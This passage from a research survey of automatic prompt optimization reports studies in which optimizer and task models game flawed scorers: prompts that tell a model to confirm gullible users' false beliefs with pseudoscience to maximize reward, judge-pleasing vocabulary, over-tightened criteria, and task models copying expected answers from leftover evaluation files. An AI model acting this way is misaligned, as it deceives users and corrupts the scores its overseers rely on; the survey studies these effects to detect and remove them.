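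None of these figures shows that an edit caused a gain or a loss. Optimizer models may add directives mainly when a prompt is already doing badly, in which case directives would accompany losses without causing them. The weights can't fully correct for this because they don't account for what happened earlier in each search. Optimizer models also change several things at once, and in 24% of revisions, directives and requests for step-by-step reasoning appeared together.

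In the same paper's main data, inserting step-by-step wording was associated with slightly lower maths accuracy, though the association didn't survive correction. But when Gong and Wen added a structured step-by-step instruction to a plain prompt in a small experiment, a small model's score on 25 GSM8K questions rose from 28% to 60%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the model and the wording were different. Still, a developer who mistook the association for an effect might have removed a useful instruction. Gong and Wen also combined their associations into a score for predicting which types of task benefit from optimization. The score did worse than chance on task types that weren't used to build it, although it was built from only five types.

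### A false rule that raised accuracy

Deleting part of a prompt tests more directly what that part does. Melcer and colleagues did this with a prompt that performed unusually well on the Web of Lies puzzles. The prompt came from a run in which a judging model, rather than the answer key, supplied feedback on the task model's answers. They had a record of the critiques that led to the prompt.

The prompt has eight sections. Melcer and colleagues tested versions with one section missing and versions with only one section, running each version five times. They identified the third section as important. That section tells the task model never to accept "unknown" too soon, because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". This claim is false, since "unknown" is sometimes the correct answer.

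The log shows how the rule arose:

1. In one round, the task model answered "unknown" to everything.
2. The judging model gave one of these answers a score of zero, insisting that all three people in the puzzle were truthful. It was mistaken, since one person's status really was impossible to determine.
3. The critique of the answers concluded that the task model gave up too easily, which was right, and that the puzzles have definitive answers, which was wrong.
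4. The critique of the prompt repeated both points, and the optimizer model wrote them into the new prompt. Over the next two rounds, it made the wording more extreme.

The rule raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely correct in this dataset and the task model used it too often. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers should be "unknown" and the task model says "unknown" 40 times, including those ten. If a rule forces it to choose "yes" or "no", it loses ten correct answers, but its accuracy still rises if it gets more than ten of the other 30 right. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, because the rule exploits how common each answer is.

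When the feedback contained the correct answers, the optimizer model usually wrote milder, more accurate advice, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". The task model often followed this only partly and gave up anyway, so the advice was less effective than the false rule.

The deletion test can't fully isolate the rule's effect. The third section also contains sound advice, such as assuming that a person is lying and following the consequences, and two later sections repeat the claim about definitive answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from better reasoning.

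The rule probably came from both the model's prior and an accurate observation about the errors. Most published logic puzzles have a single complete solution, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which filled every role in the loop, may have expected the same here. An accurate answer key would have contradicted the rule whenever the correct answer was "unknown".

In new runs with the judging model, choosing the best of five candidates each round also led to better prompts than accepting every new one (p = 0.0014). Testing a single candidate and rejecting it if it was no better made no significant difference (p = 0.44). In this setting, the benefit seems to have come mainly from having more chances to produce a very effective prompt.

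### Reasoning before the answer

The text of a prompt can also be a poor guide to what the task model will do. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) is a preregistered study of GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the optimizer model and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model. For question answering, the seed prompt required the task model to return only a single JSON object, cite its sources, limit answers to 20 words and write "UNANSWERABLE" when the text didn't contain the answer. The scorer checked only whether the answer was correct.

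On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but the task model appeared to break the other rules much more often. Valid citations, for example, fell by 11 to 42 points. All three methods met the criterion Han and Kim had set in advance for harming compliance with requirements that the scorer did not measure.

They then looked at the failed responses. The optimized prompts led the task model to reason in writing before giving the JSON object, and the experiment cut off every response at 200 tokens. Many responses ended before the object appeared, and the rules of the study counted each of these as a violation of every requirement about content. Of 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 were responses without a readable answer. Han and Kim reran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

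| HotpotQA | Seed prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Accuracy, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable answer, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning before the JSON, 1,024 tokens | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

With the higher limit, citations were slightly better than under the seed prompt, and the other requirements about content hardly changed. The demand for JSON and nothing else still failed often, which would matter to any program that can't skip over the reasoning. (The seed prompt's responses broke this rule too, usually by putting the JSON inside a code block.)

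Han and Kim ran these analyses after seeing the results, and only one of their three tasks showed the effect clearly. They also didn't test whether the written reasoning caused the higher accuracy. But the unreadable responses were almost certainly truncated, since every one was exactly 200 tokens long.

None of this would have been apparent from the prompts alone, because the key phrase of the original requirement remained in 61 of 63 cases. The prompts still asked for only JSON, while other parts of them elicited reasoning.

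The optimizer model probably didn't need feedback to come up with the instruction to reason before answering. MIPROv2's optimizer model writes instructions before it sees any scores or failures, yet its prompts produced the most reasoning. This advice has been common for years, so the model likely learned it in training, and selection would keep it wherever it raised accuracy.

In another set of runs, the code scored any response that broke a requirement as zero and reported the violation to the optimizer model. With GEPA, the share of responses in strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74% and accuracy fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, the share rose from 64% to 78% and accuracy fell by 14 points.

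### Advice and examples in chess prompts

A chess benchmark makes it easier to separate written advice from solved examples. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six prompt optimization methods on eight task models and measured accuracy on 559 puzzles. The seed prompt was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Methods that need an optimizer model used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

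Four task models improved significantly with at least one method. The table gives their accuracy with three of the methods. Random search adds solved puzzles to the prompt without using an optimizer model. SIMBA can add solved puzzles, written rules or both.

| Task model | Seed prompt | Random search | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.2% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
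| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 9.8% | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 8.8% | 9.3% | – |

Written advice contributed little to the largest gain, SIMBA's 7.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Solved examples made up 78% of SIMBA's prompts for this model, and one of the three prompts contained only the seed prompt and three solved positions. Random search gained 6.9 points from examples alone, while GEPA's written instructions had no clear effect.

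The other three models did best with GEPA's prompts, which were 2,100 to 3,600 characters long. These prompts contained mostly chess advice, along with formatting rules and a role for the model to play. Each model gained only about two points.

The source of GEPA's chess advice is unclear. The optimizer model had surely learned in training that strong players look first at checks and captures, but Lesort and colleagues had also written such advice into the feedback. After a legal but wrong move, the message to the optimizer model included the words "Reassess forcing checks, captures, threats, and replies." A prompt that recommends looking at forcing moves first might therefore repeat what the researchers wrote.

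The prompts also seem to help with puzzles more than with chess in general. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play up to ten moves against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from ten starting positions. The average quality of their moves didn't improve significantly.

### Prompts on other models

A prompt that explains how to do a task should help any model that can follow it, but one that corrects one model's tendencies may not help others. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the others. Of 49 combinations, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged.

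The prompt optimized for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. The prompt optimized for Jev 1.13 helped all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, which is more than any method achieved by optimizing for DeepSeek directly. Jev chooses from a list of legal moves and doesn't write text, so it can't benefit from advice about how to present an answer. This may have favoured a prompt with more useful chess content.

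Other studies agree that prompts usually work best on the model used in the search:

- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 as well, but by less, and occasionally made results worse.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which swapped prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one text follows from another, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%.
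- *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) covers the correction of grammatical errors. A prompt optimized for Gemini slightly improved Claude's score, but it cut the score of the much smaller Qwen3 8B from 50.7 to 23.6, because the model then missed most of the errors.

Some of the drop on other models may be due to chance. Lesort and colleagues picked each prompt for its high test score on its own model, so that score includes some luck that doesn't carry over to other models.

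Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, claim that optimized prompts contain reasoning strategies specific to one model. They used GEPA to improve DeepSeek-V3.2's prompts for formal algebra proofs and for GPQA. The prompts roughly doubled in length and gained specialist advice, such as when to use Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial can be factored.

The results don't really support the claim. On three other models, the final prompt never did worse than the prompt GEPA started from, and it raised GPT-5.4 mini's algebra score from 50% to 61%. A human-written prompt beat it in three of the six comparisons, but this means only that the optimized prompt wasn't the best available. The percentages are also consistent with sets of 36 problems, in which case a single problem would be worth almost three points. Eisenstein's criterion is standard algebra and isn't specific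 to DeepSeek.

Some optimized advice is clearly general. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) describes a search for rules that rewrite programming problems so that models solve them more often. The search found four rules in every combination of model and benchmark, including one that puts mathematical notation into plain words. Other rules suited a single benchmark or model. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts optimized for three models to answer questions about images were also tested on a fourth. They scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the prompts TextGrad had written for that fourth model, but lower than a prompt optimized for it with the paper's own method. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B had also helped GPT-4.1 mini.

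A prompt can also fail to help because the new model doesn't need it. *Cortex* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to evolve a set of rules for coding agents, and the rules raised Haiku's success rate on one group of tasks by 67 points, from 21%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 89% of the time without the rules, and they added only 6 points, a difference that could be chance. In a further test with Sonnet, two of the set's four items appeared unnecessary, though the evidence for one was weak. Those two items may have been general advice that Sonnet didn't need. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that a prompt exploits one model's quirks.

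### Tracing a sentence to its source

An optimized prompt is most informative when it contains something the optimizer model couldn't have guessed. In Yang and Shi's routing task, exact queue names such as "trust_safety" had to come from feedback. A rule that contradicts the answer key, like the one about definitive answers, must have come from a source other than feedback.

General advice is much harder to trace. An instruction to check each step could come from the optimizer model's training, from the errors it saw, or from wording that developers put in the meta-prompt or the feedback. The search log helps, but a critique that precedes an edit isn't necessarily based on the errors it describes. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote much the same critiques whether the errors were real or false.

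Reading a prompt does not show which words matter. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that deleting words from ordinary prompts can produce apparent gibberish that matches or outperforms prompts from leading optimization methods on several tasks. Neither human intuition nor the automatic measures tested could reliably identify which words to keep.

A better test for the online shop would compare the advice in 100 prompts written with feedback and 100 written without it, as well as their scores. If 60 of the prompts written without feedback include advice to sort messages by what the customer wants, the errors contributed little to that advice. If 70 of the prompts written with feedback include a rule to send late refunds to billing, and none of those written without it do, the rule came from the errors. Deleting each sentence in turn and retesting the prompt would then show which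 sentences raise accuracy.

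## Tests with flawed scoring rules

When a scorer works properly, the highest-scoring prompt is also the best one for the task, but with a flawed scorer these are different prompts. An experimenter who plants the flaw knows what to look for, and can check whether the optimizer model's instructions fit the task or the flaw.

Suppose the online shop replaces its exact-match program with one that gives a point whenever the correct queue's name appears anywhere in the answer. An answer that lists all four queues now always earns the point, although it is useless for sorting. An optimizer model could arrive at a prompt that produces such answers in three ways:

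- The meta-prompt describes the scoring rule, and the optimizer model realizes that listing every queue satisfies it.
- The optimizer model sees that "returns or billing" earned a point for the lamp message while "returns" did not, and infers the rule.
- The optimizer model adds "mention any other queue that might apply" as ordinary helpful advice, and the code keeps the prompt because it scores well.

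The final prompt could be the same in all three cases, so we have to know what the optimizer model's input contained. The model may have had no information about what the scorer rewards, since, as Wahi notes, keeping the outputs with high scores can be enough to exploit a flaw. This is how APE produced a prompt that told the task model to repeat the input word when asked for a rhyme.

### Three scorers with planted flaws

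In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately exploitable scorers. The optimizer model saw the examples, the task model's responses and the reward for each response, and had to work out the scoring rule from them.

| Task | What the task model had to do | What raised the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, half of which included a hint at a wrong answer | Following the hint if there was one, and otherwise answering correctly |
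| Targeted sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with false or speculative ideas, using notes on their past conversations | Agreeing with users who had followed AI advice uncritically, but not with sceptical users |
| Word chains | Build chains such as "rock, roll, dice" and criticize its own links | Presenting every link as sound, because a judging model read the criticism and could reject links on the strength of it |

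Of the GEPA prompts that made the task model exploit the scorer frequently, a "significant majority" described how to do it. Biddulph and Carroll also trained models on the same tasks by reinforcement learning and read the reasoning these models wrote before answering. At similar rates of exploitation, these models mentioned the exploit in their reasoning less consistently than the prompts did, on all three tasks. In their reasoning on the sycophancy task, they only sometimes acknowledged that the user's belief was false and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

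Part of this difference arises because GEPA can change the task model's behaviour only through words, while reinforcement learning can store an exploit in the weights. Biddulph and Carroll also chose tasks on which a model can exploit the scorer without reasoning about it first, which they expected to favour the prompts. The difference would probably be smaller on a coding task, where a model usually has to plan an exploit.

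The comparison is mainly useful to people who monitor models for reward hacking, but the prompts are also evidence about the optimizer model. A phrase that triggers an exploit by luck is unlikely to describe that exploit accurately, so an accurate description suggests that the optimizer model had identified what earned the reward.

### What the sycophancy prompt got right

One sycophancy prompt shows how much an optimizer model can work out. It opens by telling the task model how to "maximize reward", then has it search the notes for signs of how the user handles information. The prompt instructs the task model to tell "skeptics", who consult professionals or check facts, that no scientific evidence supports their suspicion, and to confirm the suspicion of "believers", who act on advice "without review", by citing covert surveillance or quantum mechanics.

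This is very close to the hidden rule. An optimizer model is very unlikely to have written it without evidence, because the usual advice for dealing with worried people doesn't include telling half of them that their fears are real.

In some runs, however, Biddulph and Carroll also showed GEPA responses from a "teacher", a model that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning. A successful teacher agrees with trusting users and corrects sceptical ones, so an optimizer model could copy this pattern without considering the rewards. The sycophancy prompt mentions an "Expert" style to emulate, which may refer to a teacher's responses.

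The optimized prompts often recommended sending sceptical users to mental health professionals. The scorer did require responses to these users to suggest talking to a human, but language models tend to give this advice anyway. The recommendation is therefore weaker evidence of inference than the split between sceptics and believers.

A stricter test would reverse the rule and reward the task model for agreeing with sceptical users and correcting trusting ones. An optimizer model that learns from the rewards would reverse its instructions. One that relies on its prior would probably still produce instructions to agree with trusting users, because flattering people who are easily convinced is a familiar way to win approval.

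Much of the sycophancy prompt concerns style. It asks for bold text at the start of most paragraphs, no section headings, a greeting with the user's name and a serious tone. Biddulph and Carroll used an automatic method to remove the parts of the prompt that didn't contribute to the reward, and it removed all of these rules. The shortened prompt kept the signs for recognizing each type of user, the opening line for each, the subjects to cite and the kind of advice to give. The optimizer model had apparently turned the style of successful responses into requirements. If most of the high-scoring responses in its input used bold text, it couldn't easily have determined that the bold text didn't contribute to the reward.

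However, at least one style rule in the original prompt, which recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", did have an effect. Without the explicit instruction to agree with believers, a similar list of jargon tended to make the task model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. The list added nothing when that instruction was present, so the shortening method could drop it. If either of two passages is enough to trigger an exploit, removing only one will make that passage look harmless, because the other still triggers the exploit.

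### Removing the exploit from the prompt

A developer who can read an exploit in a prompt can also delete it. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitization and used a language model to do it. Afterward, the reward from the flawed scorer generally fell and the task model exploited the scorer less often, while the true reward, which measures what the researchers wanted, rose. They conclude that sanitization preserves legitimate improvements, such as advice on finding the best answer.

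After sanitization, only two instructions remained in the shortened sycophancy prompt. One was to state that there is no scientific evidence and cite causes such as stress or fatigue, and the other was to give professional-sounding advice, such as seeking therapy. These instructions suit the test because all the simulated users have false or speculative ideas, but a real user with a justified suspicion would get the same denial. Sanitization removes the exploit but can leave rules that work only because of the examples used in the search.

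Sanitization can also leave part of the exploit in the prompt. In some of the hinted questions, the hint was a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. A sanitized prompt might still describe the task model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and that description alone made the task model copy the script's answer more often. Sample responses can have the same effect by demonstrating an exploit without explaining it. In these cases, sanitization reduced the hacking but didn't eliminate it. Biddulph and Carroll think a person reading the prompt carefully could probably spot such remnants.

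Reading the optimized prompt won't reveal an exploit that the task model used before the search. An early version of the word-chain task asked for criticism "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the task model often wrote none. The optimizer model therefore didn't need to discourage criticism, and its prompt didn't necessarily mention it. Biddulph and Carroll solved this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid, so the task model had to change its behaviour to use the exploit. A developer using prompt search to find flaws in a scorer should start with a task model that doesn't already exploit them.

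On two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies are hard to put into words. But GEPA did better when it was given the teacher's responses, even without the teacher's reasoning, so the optimizer model must have missed some strategies that a prompt could express.

### When the optimizer model knows the criteria

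An optimizer model that knows the criteria may still guess how to pass the test. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) studied this with requests from IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required closing line. It used 148 requests that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts, and the search rewrote each separately to make GPT-4o more reliable.

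In PrefPO, a judging model compares the responses to two versions of a prompt against a written list of criteria. The optimizer model then receives the judging model's entire conversation, including the criteria, and rewrites the version that lost. TextGrad, the method PrefPO was compared with, also based its critiques on the criteria. GPT-5 wrote the new prompts in both methods.

GPT-4.1 then checked the results for what Singhal and colleagues call prompt hacking, which means making a prompt stricter than the criteria so that it passes more often. For example, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" in one prompt and banned words that the original request allowed in another. PrefPO-Minimal is a version of PrefPO that asks the optimizer model to change as little as possible.

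| Prompts | Requests passed in all 20 attempts | Average length compared with the original | Flagged as prompt hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% (by selection) | 1 | 12.8% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 75.7% | 2.2 | 31% |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 4.7 | 37% |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 14.7 | 86% |

Most of these tighter limits are milder than reward hacking. A response with exactly 65 sentences meets a requirement of at least 50, and a person who has to stay under 300 words might sensibly aim for 250. But the extra limits rule out many good responses, and the scorer doesn't measure any resulting loss of quality.

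The label is also ambiguous. GPT-4.1 flagged 12.8% of the original requests as hacking, though no optimizer model had changed them. One asked for startup ideas for developing regions, written in English. The criteria didn't mention language, so the judge counted this as an unnecessary restriction. The judge's instructions also draw fine distinctions. A suggested range of 950 to 1,100 words is acceptable if the prompt also states the actual minimum of 900, but a rule to use a required closing phrase only once counts as hacking. GPT-4.1 usually gave the same verdict all three times it judged a prompt, but no person checked whether those verdicts were right.

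Length may explain much of the difference between methods. The judge examined every line and flagged a prompt if any line added a restriction, so longer prompts had more chances to fail. Suppose that each stretch of text as long as an original request has the same 12.8% chance of containing a flagged restriction. The expected rate for a prompt *L* times as long is then

$$1-(1-0.128)^{L}$$

which gives 26% for PrefPO-Minimal, 47% for PrefPO and 87% for TextGrad. The real rates were 31%, 37% and 86%. This is a rough calculation, because prompt lengths varied widely and text added by an optimizer model is not like the text of an ordinary request. Still, it suggests that TextGrad's high rate may have more to do with how much it writes than with a greater tendency to game the criteria.

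Singhal and colleagues suggest instead that comparing two responses leads to more cautious edits than criticizing one, but their experiment doesn't test this separately. Asking for minimal changes roughly halved the length of PrefPO's prompts and slightly lowered the share that were flagged, but fewer requests passed all 20 attempts.

Some prompts also contain guesses about how the scoring program works. One request was for a poem about two people in a coffee shop that ends with the line "Is there anything else I can help with?" TextGrad's prompt for this request is 4,002 characters long. It has GPT-4o confirm that the Python expression `output.endswith(target)` is true and that the last character has the ASCII code for a question mark. It also bans apostrophes and accented letters throughout the poem, which have nothing to do with the closing line. The optimizer model evidently added these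 rules to prevent any formatting error that a strict, literal check might catch. Most of them were unnecessary, since PrefPO's 350-character prompt for the same request passed every attempt.

An optimizer model can therefore have a detailed prior about scorers as well as tasks. In this case, the prior made it too cautious. If the scoring program really could be fooled, the same knowledge might help it guess an exploit before seeing any scores.

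### A judge's preferred vocabulary

Developers usually don't know in advance what is wrong with their scorer. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes the failures that appeared over several months of optimizing prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code-quality ratings. In one case, the task model flagged defects in contracts and explained them, and a judging model compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimizer model changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the task model was no more precise at identifying defects.

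Wahi gives two accounts of how this happened. In one passage, the optimizer model "observed" that the judge weighted certain keywords heavily. In another, Wahi says that nothing in the edit history pointed to this preference and that "optimization pressure found it". The first account describes inference, but the second could also describe a lucky edit that selection kept.

Inference seems more likely given how the system works. A model called the Critic receives the failed training cases with their verdicts and writes a diagnosis, which the optimizer model uses to draft an edit. Wahi reports another example in which the judge rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. A few verdicts like that would be enough to reveal the judge's preference.

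That example also makes the gain harder to interpret. If the judge had been rejecting good explanations for their wording, some of the increase may have corrected scores that were too low. Wahi calls the whole gain "lexical camouflage" because precision in finding defects stayed the same. But a task model can get better at explaining defects without getting better at finding them, so the unchanged precision doesn't rule out better explanations.

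The suites that scored explanations separately were also small, with fewer than 20 cases each, so 23.1% is probably three out of 13. Since no whole number of cases out of 13 gives 80.0%, the two rates probably cover different sets of cases. Wahi ran each evaluation once and used models from a single family. The incident shows that a prompt search can produce this kind of exploit, but not how often.

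### A faulty answer key and a missing rubric

A faulty answer key in the same project is better evidence that the optimizer model responded to feedback. The program that imported human reviews marked a contract clause as acceptable whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The task model correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but this counted as an error under the answer key. The optimizer model responded by deleting the rules on tax compliance from the prompt.

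The optimizer model's prior can't easily explain this edit, because removing a correct legal rule conflicts with general knowledge of contracts. Unlike most of the false answers that Melcer and colleagues used, a false label on a contract can make a rule that applies to many contracts look wrong. But this was a single incident without a control, and the edit came from a loop in which the Critic had already identified the correct report as the problem.

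Another exploit almost certainly arose by accident. In an early prototype, the optimizer model revised the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The loop measured the average difference between the judge's ratings and reference ratings. One new prompt contained the placeholder "[...Core Rubrics...]" instead of the scoring rubric. Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose that the evaluation program couldn't read, so the program recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. The average difference fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop therefore kept the broken prompt.

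A constant rating can have a lower average error than a real judge when the judge is too generous. Suppose the reference ratings for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.33, while rating every program 3 gives 0.67.

Language models often use placeholders for text they mean to leave unchanged, so the optimizer model was probably abbreviating. It would have had to know about the default rating to plan the exploit, and nothing suggests that it did. The prompt with this careless edit won the selection step, and Wahi reports that only a human audit caught the problem.

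Such incidents were fairly uncommon. In about 50 rounds of optimization, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, even though another language model had approved them. Three told the task model to read files or run commands. Such instructions could give it access to stored answers, but they are also common advice for AI agents, so they aren't evidence that the optimizer model was looking for an exploit.

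In early runs on a set of 47 contract cases, some task models opened files left over from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers, which gave them a perfect score. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%. An error in the test set exposed the copying. One case required the task model to report a full stop as a serious violation, and the runs with access to the files passed it, although a model would not have reached that answer by analysing the contract.

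Wahi now includes impossible cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. These cases can reveal copied answers, but they wouldn't have caught the preamble of preferred terms, which raised the pass rate without making it perfect.

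## Whether the loop pursues a goal, and what the optimizer model adds

In the tests with flawed scorers, a careless placeholder and an accurate description of a hidden reward rule both raised scores. Only the description suggests that the optimizer model had identified what the scorer rewarded. Whether a loop that raises scores in these ways pursues a goal depends on how pursuing a goal is defined, and some definitions fit the whole loop better than any of its parts.

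### The loop as an optimizing system

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of end states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the later steps correct the error and reach the same answer. A bottle cap is not an optimizing system, because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has escaped.

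The online shop's loop mostly passes the test for pursuing a goal. If someone replaced its best prompt with the seed prompt after three rounds and had the code rescore it, the scores would probably rise again. But if the code kept the old score of 18, every new candidate would have to beat 18, and the loop could stall. There are also starting points from which a loop can't improve, as in the Banking77 runs that never scored above zero.

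Flint also asks how easily a small change can give a system a new target. A ball in a valley can't easily be made to roll elsewhere, but changing a few memory cells can send a robot to a different place. Prompt search is like the robot, since Agrawal and colleagues made GEPA search for harmful prompts just by reversing the score.

It is harder to say which part of the loop does the optimizing. A person needs a liver to earn money, but Flint argues that it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing for money. It may also make no sense to ask whether the optimizer model alone is optimizing, since the loop also needs the scorer and the code that compares scores. We can still ask what changes when someone alters one of these parts.

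### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) separates two things people call optimization. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best, so its failed attempts don't matter. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, so it has to act on partial information and every decision affects the outcome.

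Prompt search as a whole is a selection process, but Demski points out that an efficient search usually contains something like a controller, which decides what to try next. That choice matters because each test takes time or money. The controller may even build a model of which options score well and use it to plan the next test.

The optimizer model can fill this role, but it doesn't have to. MIPROv2 uses a statistical model for most of it, and in EvoPrompt the code chooses the parent prompts.

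The optimizer model matters more when tests are expensive, because fewer candidates can be tested. Suppose one model writes a good prompt in one draw out of ten and a better model in one out of two. With 40 candidates and a scorer that reliably identifies good prompts, even the weaker model has a 98.5% chance of producing at least one that is found. With only one candidate, the chances are 10% and 50%. A study with a large budget can therefore understate how much the optimizer model matters in a short search.

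### The goal of a search and the goals of its products

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a search process selected a system to do from what the system itself tries to achieve. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that do well on an objective represented inside it. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but most plants don't search for ways to do so, and people often pursue other aims.

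When a search produces a system that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the search's criterion the base objective and the system's own criterion the mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ even if they favor the same behavior throughout training. For example, if all the doors in a set of training mazes are red, a system meant to find doors may learn to look for red things instead, and its training score won't show the difference.

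For the shop, the base objective is the number of correctly sorted messages. The product is the task model with its finished prompt, which can sort messages well without trying to maximize anything. It can still have learned the wrong rule. For example, a prompt that sends every message containing "cracked" to returns may score perfectly until a customer reports a cracked password.

Some finished prompts do mention a goal. The sycophancy prompt that GEPA found included instructions for how to "maximize reward". A task model could respond by considering several answers and choosing the one likely to earn the most reward, or by following the rules in the prompt. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the task model is an optimizer only if it compares answers this way, and its answers alone may not show whether it does. Demski thinks a definition based on internal search is too narrow, because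 plants and guided missiles can steer effectively without such a search.

Prompt search also differs from the case Hubinger and colleagues mainly had in mind, where the outer search is a simple algorithm such as gradient descent. In prompt search, a trained language model writes the candidate prompts. An earlier search, the model's own training, produced that model and may have given it objectives.

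### Two measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. For a single decision, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{k}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}$$

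Here *d* is the decision, *s* the situation, *k* the number of options and *U* the assumed goal. The prediction π<sub>β</sub> gives higher probability to decisions that serve the goal, and β sets how strongly it favors them. The last term subtracts the accuracy of a random guess.

In their example, cheese appears on a mouse's left or right with equal probability. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the highest possible value, 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time gets 0.19, and one that moves at random gets zero.

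The same calculation applies to the shop. Suppose an experimenter makes two versions of the records, one with late refunds under "billing" and one with them under "account", and picks a version at random for each run. An optimizer model whose rule matches the records 80% of the time gets 0.19. One that always writes "billing" is right half the time and gets zero. But if the experimenter had used only the "billing" records, this second model would have got 0.69, so a habit can look like perfect pursuit of a goal when the scorer never changes.

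Measured goal-directedness depends on the choice of goal. Any system with fixed responses is perfectly goal-directed towards producing those responses, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. For prompt search, the score is a more informative target than the prompt's wording. Success at an easy task is weak evidence of goal-directedness, because many policies would succeed. The measurement may also be misleadingly low if the system pursues a goal that nobody thought to test.

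Low values can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this with

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R^{*}-R_0}$$

where *R* is the model's average performance, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the performance of random choices, and *R*<sup>*</sup> is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. They estimate *R*<sup>*</sup> by testing the model on each part of the task separately. If an optimizer model's analysis of errors is good enough to support a ten-point gain, but its rewrites gain only six points and random edits gain none, its goal-directedness is 0.6.

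Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025 on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The measurements of block height were noisy, but the models could take any number of them. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Current models may do better, but an optimizer model in prompt search could fail in the same way, diagnosing errors superficially when it also has to write a new prompt, even if it is capable of diagnosing them well.

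### Bounded services and a single outcome score

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI can become very capable as a collection of services, each with a limited task, without becoming an agent that pursues a goal in the wider world. There is no standard way to combine the aims of several services into one. Services can compete or criticize each other's proposals. A service that works as a fixed function, such as a translator, can't negotiate with the others.

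Drexler also argues that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. Stronger optimization can narrow what a system does, just as optimizing a car for racing makes it useless for carrying a busload of passengers. Ordinary prompt search fits the description of a bounded task well, since it has a fixed set of examples, a limited budget and a single prompt as its output.

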